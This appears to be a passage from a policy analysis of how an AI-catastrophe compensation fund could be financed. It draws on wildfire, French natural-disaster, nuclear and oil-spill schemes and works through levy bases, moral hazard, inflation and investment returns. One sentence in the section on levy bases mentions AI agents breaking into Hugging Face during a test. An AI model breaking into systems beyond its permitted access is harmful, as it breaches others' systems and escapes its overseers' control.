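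By June 30, 2026, the original account held $15.1 billion in assets and had paid no Eaton claims, though payments were expected soon. The second account held nothing. Its administrator can activate it when a new fire makes that necessary, but it lapses if it has not been activated by the end of 2028. Most of its income is years away, so it would probably have to borrow if a large fire happened soon.

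The administrator does not expect the whole fund to run out within three years, mainly because the second account now covers later fires. Claims also take years to settle, and Pacific Gas & Electric is still finishing payments for a 2019 fire. But the new account is only half of the $36 billion that a durable fund would need, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes*, the study that SB 254 required. The Legislature passed another wildfire law in 2026 but postponed addressing the fund's long-term durability until 2027, according to Firehouse's *New California Law Doesn't Protect Wildfire Survivors from Getting Elbowed out*.

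One fire cannot show that the frequency has risen. Two of the three companies assumed in their accounts that the fund would last 20 years. If that meant one fire large enough to exhaust the fund every 20 years on average, there was a 24% chance of such a fire in the first five and a half years. The case is better evidence of how long it takes to refill a fund. Lawmakers acted quickly, within a year, but the new money will not start to arrive until 2029. If the frequency of the incidents an AI fund covers doubled every two years, it would nearly quadruple between a disaster in 2025 and the first payment in 2029.

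### France's natural-disaster surcharge

France has insured its residents against natural disasters since 1982 by adding a surcharge to property insurance. Insurers can pass much of the risk to the Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), a public reinsurer with a state guarantee. The surcharge is a fixed percentage of each premium, so CCR's income rises when people insure more property but not when droughts and floods become more costly.

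By 2023, CCR had drawn on its reserves in seven of eight years, according to *Bilan du régime d'indemnisation des risques de catastrophes naturelles* (2025). That December the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, signed an order to raise the surcharge in January 2025 from 12% to 20% for homes and businesses, and from 6% to 9% for vehicles. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, CCR's reserve had fallen almost to zero by the end of 2024. The bill's sponsors say that another round of floods like those of the previous winter might have forced CCR to call on the state guarantee for the first time since the storms of 1999.

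The increase worked in its first year. CCR's turnover rose by 51.9% to €1.88 billion in 2025, and it made a profit of €130 million on its insurance business after eight years of losses, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026). One good year does not show that 20% is enough, and the bill's sponsors argue that the rise was necessary but will not keep the scheme in balance for long.

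France waited through most of a decade of losses and then raised the surcharge by two-thirds. That pace may suit a climate risk that builds up over decades. If the frequency of AI disasters doubled every two years, a two-thirds increase would cover only about 18 months of growth, and after eight years of delay the levy would be a sixteenth of the fair amount.

*Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026), written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, compares 14 such programmes, including the French scheme. Several are under severe financial strain. The US flood insurance programme is heavily in debt, and it met a political backlash when it tried to move its prices closer to the actual risk. Schernberg recommends that such schemes plan for regular adaptation from the start.

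## Who should pay the levy, and should riskier developers pay more?

A fund has to divide its levy among its members. How it does so can affect how carefully they behave, and therefore how often the fund has to pay out.

### Ways to divide the levy

Revenue is the easiest base to measure because auditors already check it and companies cannot easily hide it. But it follows risk only loosely, since a company that sells homework help to millions of students can earn more than one whose software controls power stations. Some dangerous activity earns nothing. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. A company could also reduce its levy by bundling AI with office software and recording most of the income as software sales. When developers cut prices, revenue grows more slowly than use, so the levy would fall behind the expected loss.

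Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A fund can charge for it before anyone uses the model, and the largest training runs are hard to hide. Because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute each year, Trout bases the fee in his 2024 indemnity scheme on *effective compute*, which multiplies the number of operations by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A run with algorithms four times as efficient as the standard would count as four times as large. Developers could still avoid part of the fee by training a small model on the output of a big one. The fee also doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

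Basing the levy on tokens served would be like basing car insurance on miles driven. The token count rises with use, and developers already track it for billing. But each developer decides how to split text into tokens, so it could change its method to lower its levy. The count also doesn't reflect what the text is used for.

Capability level is a better guide to the worst harm a model could cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, because no private tester could produce such scores. But a levy based on capability would give developers a reason to score low, as a capability threshold would, and they would pay as much for a model that never left the laboratory as for an equally capable one with a billion users.

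Deployment in risky settings, such as power grids, hospitals and banks, is probably the best guide to how much a failure would cost. It is also the hardest to measure, because developers often don't know how their customers use a model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to track how policyholders use AI. Even good tracking would miss misuse, because people planning cyberattacks won't disclose their plans.

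Suppose five developers share the $0.8 billion levy from the running example and together earn $100 billion a year. Of the three larger developers, one runs a popular chatbot, one is a research laboratory, and one offers cheap models through its cloud business. Of the two smaller ones, one sells AI agents to power companies and banks, and the other publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

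| Levy based on | Chatbot company | Laboratory | Cloud company | Agent company | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $360 million | $240 million | $120 million | $64 million | $16 million |
| Training compute | $240 million | $280 million | $160 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Tokens served | $280 million | $120 million | $360 million | $24 million | $16 million |
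| Capability level | $240 million | $240 million | $160 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Risky settings | $80 million | $200 million | $80 million | $400 million | $40 million |

The fund collects the same total in every row, but the agent company's bill ranges from $24 million to $400 million, or 5% of its revenue. A fund could combine the bases, for example by weighting each token according to the model's capability and the setting.

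All five bases measure how much a company does, which economists call its activity level, but none measures the precautions it takes, which they call its care level. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven, and care is how cautiously she drives each one.

### How the division changes the fund's size

If the last row of the table matches the true risks, the agent company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. It could spend $100 million a year on safeguards that cut the chance to 1%, reducing expected damage by $200 million a year.

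Under the revenue levy, that $200 million saving would lower every member's bill in proportion to its revenue. The agent company would keep 8% of it, or $16 million, so buying the safeguards would not be worth it for the company. If its levy depended on its own risk, it would keep the full saving and buy them.

Without any fund, a company that could pay at most $5 billion in damages would save only $50 million a year in expected costs by buying the safeguards, so it would not buy them either. A fund can therefore make companies more careful than they would be without it if it prices risk well, but more careless if its levy doesn't depend on how careful they are.

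Making each member pay the first part of the losses from its own disaster would also help, but under the revenue levy the agent company would buy the safeguards only if that part were at least about $9 billion, which is more than the company could pay.

The agent company's decision alone would reduce the frequency of disasters from 0.04 to 0.03 a year. The next table compares these two cases with a third, in which every member of the fund becomes twice as likely to cause a disaster.

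| Events per year | Fair levy | Chance that an event comes before a levy of $0.8 billion has saved $20 billion | Balance for a 99.5% chance of lasting ten years, before levies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | $0.6 billion | 53% | $40 billion |
| 0.04 | $0.8 billion | 63% | $60 billion |
| 0.08 | $1.6 billion | 86% | $80 billion |

Cutting the frequency of incidents by a quarter saves $200 million a year in expected claims. The members could spend that much on inspections and break even, before counting the benefit of needing a smaller reserve.

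Some existing schemes take almost no account of how careful each payer is. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed charge per barrel. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that national compensation funds of this kind produce the worst moral hazard, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The prediction is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure the effect for oil. The US government once charged nuclear operators an indemnity fee proportional to each plant's maximum power. Trout points out that an operator could lower this fee only by choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage.

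Trout and colleagues cite only one study on moral hazard under the federal terrorism programme. No attacks have been certified, so any evidence of moral hazard has to come from how insured companies behave rather than from claims. The nuclear liability system, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income.

### Can an insurer make developers more careful?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm from frontier AI if the law is designed for it. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm when companies would otherwise take too little care and insurers do enough to reduce risk to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout thinks frontier AI companies meet the first condition because they are racing for market share, could not pay for the worst disasters, and fund safety research that also benefits their rivals.

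To meet the second, he proposes compulsory insurance for a few frontier developers, covering named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. A developer could not use a captive (an insurer it owns), because a subsidiary is in a poor position to restrain its parent.

The large sums are meant to force the insurer to study the risk before anything goes wrong, because waiting to learn the right price from claims would be ruinous. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million.

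They also told Trout that a few insurers might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 6% to 10%, an insurer would break even if it paid out in full once every 10 to 17 years, before expenses and any margin for uncertainty. At that price, $2 billion of cover for each of five developers would cost between $0.6 billion and $1 billion a year in total. That is about as much as the whole levy in the running example, for a tenth of the cover per disaster.

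A mutual should be cheaper because it returns surpluses to its members. It could also borrow engineers from them, as the nuclear industry's institute does. If the developers refused to form one, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers must jointly offer the cover. He expects the association to charge more than a mutual and probably invest less in preventing losses.

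Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurance to do little for safety, based on evidence from cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and reward companies that adopted them, as fire insurers reward sprinklers.

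The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers still set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. They rely on questionnaires, which can record that a company uses multi-factor authentication but miss old accounts without it. A company that improves its security therefore pays much the same as before, so premiums give it little incentive to improve. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums afterwards.

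In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add two reasons to expect the same with AI. Insurers that ask for thorough technical inspections risk losing customers to rivals that don't. And a liability insurer can cut its costs by reducing lawsuits rather than harm. After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports and audits rather than wait for insurers.

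Trout replies that even crude prices discourage excessive activity. A company that serves more customers in riskier industries pays more, whatever its safeguards, so expansion costs it money now. He adds that insurers can refuse cover to companies without certain protections, and that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers.

His point about activity is sound, but the effect may be small. If the agent company expanded by half, it would add $200 million a year to expected claims. Under a 0.8% revenue levy, it would pay another $32 million, less than a sixth of that. This would do little to deter a company competing for a market that could be worth trillions.

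Schwarcz and Wolff describe many insurers competing for customers who can leave, whereas Trout wants a single mutual with a handful of members who cannot switch. He predicts that a broad scheme requiring only about $100 million of cover would do little or nothing for safety. Cyber insurance is therefore weak evidence against his mutual, although it shows how hard it is to rate a company's safeguards.

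The commercial success of cyber insurance does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff either. The US market is now worth $16.6 billion a year, according to Abraham and Sharkey's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims came to only 32% of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Crude prices were enough to keep insurers profitable, so they might also raise the right total for an AI fund, but without making anyone safer.

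The wider evidence Trout reviews is mixed. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to reduce accidents, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases them. One study of car insurance found strong evidence that it makes drivers more careless. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. This evidence suggests that a fund for rare disasters has a fair chance of reducing risk only if it monitors its members closely.

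### Inspections in the nuclear industry

Nuclear insurers measure how careful plant operators are. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool that covers operators' liability to the public, employs its own engineers. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes on-site inspections that inform pricing and lead to recommendations for reducing losses. The results determine an *engineering rating factor*, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium.

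Trout reports that the factor agrees fairly well with the regulator's reports and with a private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. This shows that different inspectors see the same weaknesses, but there have been almost no accidents to test whether the ratings predict them.

An AI fund's ratings would not have to be perfect. If inspectors recognised only half of the improvement from the agent company's safeguards, the company's levy would still fall by $100 million, just enough to cover the cost of the safeguards.

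The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers their own losses, such as damage to a reactor. They therefore pay for each other's accidents, and INPO inspects them all. The commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO puts pressure on its members. At a yearly meeting, its president showed the chief executives a ranking of every company from best to worst, which one executive called "management by embarrassment". INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their wording because executives worried about the risks of publication. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says discussions have become more candid.

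INPO can also do more than embarrass companies. Its inspectors found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant were unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the company's chief executive changed little. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the senior managers, and the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the needed changes, and safety and reliability improved.

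American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also list stricter regulation, mergers that put plants under fewer operators, and electricity markets that rewarded reliable plants. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from peer inspection.

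They trace the operators' cooperation to a shared danger. One chief executive told his colleagues that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", because the country could replace nuclear power with other sources after a bad accident. Banks had less reason to police each other before the 2008 crisis, since governments consider banking essential. If AI becomes as essential as banking, developers will have less reason to fear that one company's disaster will shut down the whole industry.

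Peer monitoring may still be possible even though AI companies also guard technical secrets from each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025), outlining Friedman's plan for shared liability, points out that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals although they compete fiercely for clients. Developers would also have a financial motive to monitor each other, because if five equal members had to refill the fund after a $20 billion disaster, each would pay $4 billion.

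The inspectors' incentives matter too. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against relying on auditors who lose nothing when they are wrong. American car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want its ratings to be accurate. A fund that employed its own inspectors would pay for AI incidents, so it would also want accurate inspections, provided the members being inspected could not overrule the inspectors.

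### Who has to join?

If membership is voluntary, a levy that ignores risk may drive out the safest companies first. Under the revenue levy, the chatbot company pays $360 million a year but adds only $80 million to expected claims. If it leaves, the laboratory's bill rises from $240 million to $393 million, against expected claims of $200 million, so it leaves too. The cloud company follows, then the open-weight developer, and only the agent company remains. Real members might stay for the protection even if their levy exceeded their expected claims, but the example shows why a fund needs compulsory membership, risk-based levies, or both.

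Companies also need a reason to want insurance. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance will probably not make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are also legally liable for it.

Small developers could not afford the same cover as the largest ones. At 6% to 10% of the amount insured, a $2 billion policy would cost up to $200 million a year, more than many start-ups earn. Trout would limit compulsory cover to the frontier companies, or let the amount rise with activity. American antitrust law also restricts a mutual's freedom to turn companies away, because insurers' partial exemption does not protect boycotts. If only companies above a threshold must join, the fund has to decide whether to pay the victims when a company below it causes a disaster. If such companies caused one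 $20 billion event every 250 years on average, paying their victims would add $80 million a year to the members' levy.

*Open-weight models* are hard to charge for on most of the bases. The developer cannot count the tokens, see the settings in which the model is used or withdraw a faulty model, and it may earn little from it. In the table, the open-weight developer pays $16 million under a revenue or token levy and $80 million under one based on compute or capability. A fund can assess compute and capability before release, but a single charge at that point would have to cover every year the model stays in use. If the model added one chance in 1,000 of a $20 billion disaster each year for five years, the fair charge would be $100 million.

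*Foreign developers* could be required to join the fund before selling AI services in the country that runs it, much as nearly every American state requires car owners to carry insurance, wherever the car was made. The government has little power over a foreign company that posts a model online but has no customers or assets in the country. In that case, the fund could charge the cloud companies that run the model for local customers, although people who run it on their own machines would still pay nothing.

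*Companies that leave* may have models in use for years afterwards. Insurers handle delayed claims with two kinds of policy. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened while it was in force, however late the claim arrives, while a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. Under occurrence policies, insurers paid claims for decades for workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the companies responsible no longer existed when the claims arrived, so insurers could not collect those companies' share of the losses or raise their premiums.

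An AI fund would have a similar problem if a member closed or withdrew. Suppose the agent company leaves and its customers keep using its agents for two more years. The expected claims are $800 million, a tenth of the company's yearly revenue. A failing company could not pay that when it left, so the fund would have to collect it as a deposit while the company was still earning.

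## How do inflation and investment returns change the sum?

So far, the running example has used a fixed cost of $20 billion per event and no return on the fund's savings. In practice, compensation costs rise every year, and a fund can invest its balance. Inflation can keep the balance from ever reaching the cost of an event, while investment returns usually make it reach that cost only a few years sooner.

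### A levy that stays flat

If claims inflation is 4% and the levy stays at $0.8 billion, an event that cost $20 billion at the start costs about $53 billion after 25 years. Members have paid $20 billion by then, or 38% of that cost. Waiting longer does not help, because inflation adds $0.8 billion to the cost of an event in the first year, which is the whole levy, and more in every later year.

If π is the rate of claims inflation, the members have paid λSt after t years and an event costs S × exp(πt), so

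share of one event that the fund can pay = λt × exp(−πt)

This share peaks at λ/(eπ) after 1/π years, then declines. A flat levy with no investment income can therefore save enough for a whole event only if π is below λ/e. That limit is about 1.5% a year for an event that happens once in 25 years, and less than 0.4% for one in 100 years.

A fund can raise the levy in step with claims inflation, invest its savings, or do both:

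| Levy | Savings earn | Balance after 25 years | Share of a $53 billion event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Nothing | $20 billion | 38% |
| Rises 4% a year | Nothing | $34 billion | 64% |
| Flat | 4% a year | $34 billion | 64% |
| Rises 4% a year | 4% a year | $53 billion | 100% |

The earlier calculations in constant dollars hold only if the levy rises with claims inflation and the fund's investments earn as much as claims inflation. Raising the levy preserves the value of new payments, but not of money already in the fund.

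A fund with a fixed payout cap has no such problem, because it never owes more than the cap. Victims bear the cost of inflation instead. After 25 years of 4% inflation, a $20 billion payment would repair only as much harm as $7.5 billion does today.

Inflation matters most if disasters stay rare. Over ten years, 4% annual inflation raises the cost of an event by 48%. If the frequency of events doubled every two years, the expected number per year would rise 32-fold over the same period, and an error in the price index would hardly matter.

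### Which prices to follow

Consumer prices are the obvious index because governments publish them every month and nobody in the industry can influence them. But they measure what households buy, and the bill for an AI disaster would include transformers, hospital care, lost earnings and court awards. Each alternative index also leaves something out:

| Index | Costs it follows well | Costs it misses |
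|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | Personal belongings, living expenses | Care that insurers or governments pay for, industrial equipment, court awards |
| Wages | Lost earnings, the labour in repairs and nursing | Materials, drugs, court awards |
| Medical prices | The price of a given treatment | New and more expensive treatments, damage to property |
| Construction costs | Rebuilding | Injuries, lost business |

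Court awards are the hardest cost to index because juries can become more generous even when prices don't change. Insurers call this trend social inflation, and no official index measures it.

A levy tied to consumer prices gradually falls short if claims rise faster. If consumer prices rise 2.5% a year and claims rise 4%, the levy will be 14% too low after ten years and 30% too low after 25.

The right mix of costs in the index depends on the disaster. Losses from a blackout would mostly be repairs and lost business, while losses from an epidemic would mostly be medical care and deaths. Carpenter and colleagues propose having insurers price imaginary AI disasters, which could give a fund a better index. If insurers priced the same blackout every year and their estimate rose from $15 billion one year to $15.9 billion the next, claims inflation for blackouts would be 6%. The scenario would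 have to keep the number of affected customers the same. If more hospitals come to depend on one model, its failure will cost more because it is more severe, not because prices have risen.

### How existing schemes adjust

American reactor owners must pay a retrospective premium if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers. The law requires the regulator to raise the maximum premium in line with consumer prices at least once every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) most recently raised the maximum from $131.1 million to $158.0 million per reactor, and the limit on an owner's annual payments from $20.5 million to $24.7 million. The next adjustment should come in 2028.

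Prices rose by almost 21% in the five years between adjustments, so just before the 2023 increase the old premium had lost a sixth of its value. The same delay would permanently reduce a levy's income. If claims inflation is 4%, a fund that resets its levy every five years collects about 9% less than it needs.

The law sets the operator's own insurance differently, tying it to the most that insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* therefore raised the requirement from $450 million to $500 million. This keeps the requirement within what operators can buy, but a similar rule for AI could leave a large gap because insurers sell little AI cover.

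The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund combines both approaches. Its income came mainly from a tax of 9 cents a barrel, which Congress did not index. The Oil Pollution Act does require the government to adjust spillers' liability limits for changes in consumer prices at least every three years, and the fund can pay for damage above those limits.

Suppose a spill costs $300 million and the spiller's limit is $100 million, which leaves $200 million for the fund. If prices double, the same spill costs $600 million. The fund then pays $500 million if the limit is unchanged, or $400 million if the limit is indexed to inflation. Indexing therefore protects the fund from part of the inflation, but the fund still pays twice as much from the same 9-cent tax.

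In this case the flat tax has been enough so far. The fund's balance rose from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, mostly from tax receipts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Lapses in the tax have been a bigger threat than inflation. The Tax Adviser lists expiries in 1994, 2018 and at the end of 2025, and the first lapse lasted until 2006. The tax had still not been reinstated in June 2026. The IRS (2026) confirmed that oil companies now pay only the 18-cent tax for the Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste sites. Congress indexed the Superfund tax to inflation but not the oil spill tax.

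The federal terrorism insurance programme stops paying when insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Congress chose that figure in 2002 and has never changed it. Consumer prices have since risen by more than 75%, so the cap is now worth less than $58 billion in 2002 dollars.

| Sum | Current figure | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retrospective premium | Up to $158 million per reactor, since 2023 | With consumer prices, at least every five years |
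| Nuclear operator's own insurance | $500 million per reactor | With the amount insurers will sell |
| Oil spiller's liability limit | Varies by ship or facility | With consumer prices, at least every three years |
| Oil spill tax | None since January 1, 2026, previously 9 cents a barrel | Only when Congress acts |
| Superfund tax on oil | 18 cents a barrel in 2026 | With inflation |
| Terrorism programme's cap | $100 billion a year, since 2002 | Only when Congress acts |

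An AI fund would do best to index the levy, the payout cap and each member's own share of a loss by the same yearly rule. If it indexed only the cap, its obligations would grow faster than its income, and if it indexed only the levy, members would pay more each year for a payout cap worth less in real terms.

### What returns add

Suppose the levy rises with claims inflation, so that every sum can stay in today's money, and the fund earns a real return of r a year. The balance then grows each year by the levy, λS, plus r times whatever the fund already holds. Starting from nothing,

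balance after t years = (λS ÷ r) × (exp(rt) − 1)

The fund can pay for one event when this equals S. The S on each side cancels, which leaves exp(rt) = 1 + r/λ, and so

time to save for one event = ln(1 + r/λ) ÷ r

At a real return of 2%, the running example has r/λ = 0.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and dividing by 0.02 gives 20.3 years instead of 25. The chance that an event comes before then is

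1 − (1 + r/λ)^(−λ/r)

or about 56%, compared with 63% when savings earn nothing. Returns save members almost five years of payments but leave the fund more likely than not to fail at the first event.

The effect depends only on the ratio of r to λ, so it is larger for rarer events:

| Average time between events | Years to save with no return | Years to save at 2% | Chance that an event comes first at 2% |
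|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 9.1 | 60% |
| 25 years | 25 | 20.3 | 56% |
| 50 years | 50 | 35 | 50% |
| 100 years | 100 | 55 | 42% |
| 500 years | 500 | 120 | 21% |

A balance of $10 billion earns $200 million a year at 2%. That is a quarter of the $800 million annual levy if events come once in 25 years, and five times the $40 million levy if they come once in 500 years.

But the one-in-500-year fund would take a long time to reach $10 billion. After 30 years it would hold about $1.6 billion, or 8% of the cost of an event. Only about a quarter of that $1.6 billion would have come from returns. A fund that collects quickly gains almost nothing from returns. At 9.5 times the fair levy, a fund earning 2% would reach its first $20 billion about 24 days sooner than one earning nothing.

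Returns become more useful once the fund is full. At 2%, a balance of $20 billion earns $400 million a year, which covers half the fair levy of $800 million as long as no event happens. A balance of $40 billion would cover all of it.

These figures all depend on subtracting claims inflation, rather than consumer price inflation, from the investment return. If government bonds pay 4.5% and claims inflation is 4%, the fund's real return is 0.5%, although most investors would subtract consumer price inflation of 2.5% and call it 2%. At 0.5%, saving enough takes 23.6 years, and the chance that an event comes first is 61%. A real return of −1% raises that chance to 68%. At −4% the fund would never save enough, because losses on the balance would eventually cancel out the whole levy.

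### When the savings fall with the disaster

A disaster fund may have to sell its investments within weeks, while a pension fund can usually wait for a falling market to recover. An AI disaster could itself cause the market to fall. The largest AI companies make up a large part of the main share indexes, so a fund that bought a broad index would hold shares in some of its own members and their suppliers.

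The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The Bank also expects shared technologies and providers to connect financial firms more closely and make cyber incidents a greater threat to them. A failure at one major provider could therefore generate claims against the fund and reduce the value of its investments at the same time.

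Major share indexes had already fallen by about 4% to 6% in three months without any disaster, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England still considered valuations "stretched" on some measures and heavily dependent on AI profits that had not yet been earned. It also noted that spillovers to other markets had been limited so far.

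Suppose bonds earn a real return of 2% and shares 5%, and that shares would lose 40% of their value in an AI disaster. A fund with 60% in shares earns 3.8% a year and reaches $20 billion in 17.6 years, almost three years sooner than a fund with only bonds. But the disaster would cut that $20 billion to $15.2 billion. To have $20 billion left afterward, the fund must first reach $26.3 billion, which takes 21.3 years. That is a year longer than the bond fund needs, so in this example the higher return does not make up for the risk.

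The result depends on the assumed 40% fall in shares. If shares fell only 20%, the mixed fund would need $22.7 billion and would reach it in about 19 years, slightly sooner than the bonds. Nobody knows how far shares would fall, and the designers of a disaster fund have little reason to assume a small drop.

Existing government bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If rates go from 4% to 5%, a 10-year bond just issued at 4% with yearly interest payments loses about 8% of its price, and a 30-year bond loses about 15%. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields have reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several advanced economies, so a fund that bought long bonds a few years ago would lose money if it sold them now.

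| Asset | In ordinary years | If the fund must sell after an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term government debt | Low return that follows current interest rates | Keeps almost all its value |
| Long-term government bonds | Fixed return, which inflation can erode | Price may rise if investors want safety, but falls if interest rates have risen |
| Inflation-protected government bonds | Follows consumer prices, so it misses any extra claims inflation | Price also falls if real interest rates have risen |
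| Shares and corporate bonds | Highest average return | Price could fall steeply, especially for AI companies |

Claims from a large disaster take years to settle, so the fund would not have to sell everything at once. It could keep enough cash for emergency payments and the first year of claims, and put the rest in government bonds that mature over the following five or six years. If the fund holds each bond to maturity, a fall in the bond's price before then does not matter.

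Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays for dismantling old nuclear power stations, can take more investment risk than an AI fund could. Reactors close on a rough timetable, so its managers know roughly when they will need the money, while an AI fund would have no such warning. The fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) lists total assets of about £20.7 billion, with about £16 billion in an account at the Treasury's National Loans Fund and just over £4 billion in a mixture of other assets. The mixed assets have grown by 6.9% a year over ten years.

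### Forty years of the Nuclear Waste Fund

The United States has a much longer record with a fund that combines a flat levy, investment in government debt and costs that nobody can estimate. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, electricity companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear power they sold, and passed the fee on to customers through their bills. In return, the government promised to start taking away the companies' spent fuel by January 31, 1998.

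The act requires the Secretary of Energy to check every year whether the fee is too high or too low and to propose a change if it is. No Secretary has proposed a different amount based on these reviews. The Department of Energy's *Secretarial Determination of the Adequacy of the Nuclear Waste Fund Fee* (2013) reports that officials considered indexing the fee to inflation in 1986 and 1987 and found no "compelling case" for it. Consumer prices more than doubled over the next three decades, while the fee stayed at a tenth of a cent.

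Even so, the balance had grown to $51.4 billion by September 2025. The companies had paid in $21.8 billion, and interest and investment gains had added $37.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. The government had contributed another $3.8 billion for military waste. The programme had spent $11.5 billion, most of it on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site Congress chose for a permanent repository.

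Investment income made up for the missing indexation partly because the government never built the repository. If the government had started burying waste in 1998, it would have spent much of the balance on construction, and that money would have earned nothing more. The fund's $1.9 billion income in 2025 was also about 4% of its balance, which would only just keep pace with 4% claims inflation.

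State opposition has blocked money for Yucca Mountain since 2010, when the Department of Energy also tried to withdraw its application to build there. Electricity companies and state regulators then argued that customers should not pay for a repository the government had abandoned. In 2012, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Secretary of Energy had not properly assessed the fee, and gave him six months to do so.

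The new assessment combined three cost estimates for work lasting until 2157, two assumptions about the military's share of the cost, and seven economic forecasts. Of the 42 combinations, 16 ended in deficit and 26 in surplus, with final balances ranging from −$2.0 trillion to +$4.9 trillion in 2012 dollars. The department said it could not assign meaningful probabilities to any of them and concluded that there was no compelling evidence for changing the fee.

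Most of that range comes from compound interest. Both extremes use the same economic forecast, with a real interest rate of 3.73%, and differ mainly in the cost of the repository. At that rate, $1 grows to about $243 over 150 years, so the $4.9 trillion surplus is worth roughly $20 billion in 2012 and the $2.0 trillion deficit roughly $8 billion. The fund held $28.2 billion at the time, so the department was unsure whether it had most of that money to spare or needed about 30% more.

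Officials could have reported, more usefully, that the fee's adequacy depended on investment returns. Under the middle cost estimate and with no military contribution, the fund ended with a $55 billion surplus at a real interest rate of 1.67% and a $36 billion deficit at 0.51%. The fee was adequate if the government's long-term borrowing costs stayed well above inflation, but not if they stayed as low as markets expected in 2012.

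In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013), the D.C. Circuit called the range "absolutely useless" for deciding whether the fee was adequate. It held that the Secretary could not meet his duty by saying that he was unable to reach a conclusion. It also objected that his plan assumed a site other than Yucca Mountain, which the law did not allow. On November 19, it ordered him to propose setting the fee at zero until he complied with the act or Congress passed a new plan.

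The department warned that companies producing waste while the fee was suspended would never pay to dispose of it, because the law does not allow back-dated fees. The court accepted that the cost might pass to future customers, but said that any change in the fee has that effect. The court thought it was unfair to charge people for a "hypothetical option" whose cost the existing balance might already cover.

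The fee raised about $750 million a year until it ended in May 2014, according to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. At that rate, the fund would have collected more than $9 billion since then. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Yucca Mountain was still the only authorised site in August 2026 and had no funding.

### What government debt means in practice

The Nuclear Waste Fund keeps its money in US Treasury securities. In 2012, 76% of its investments were zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest until they mature. A 30-year zero-coupon bond loses about a quarter of its price if interest rates rise from 4% to 5%, but a fund that doesn't need the money before the bond matures can ignore the loss.

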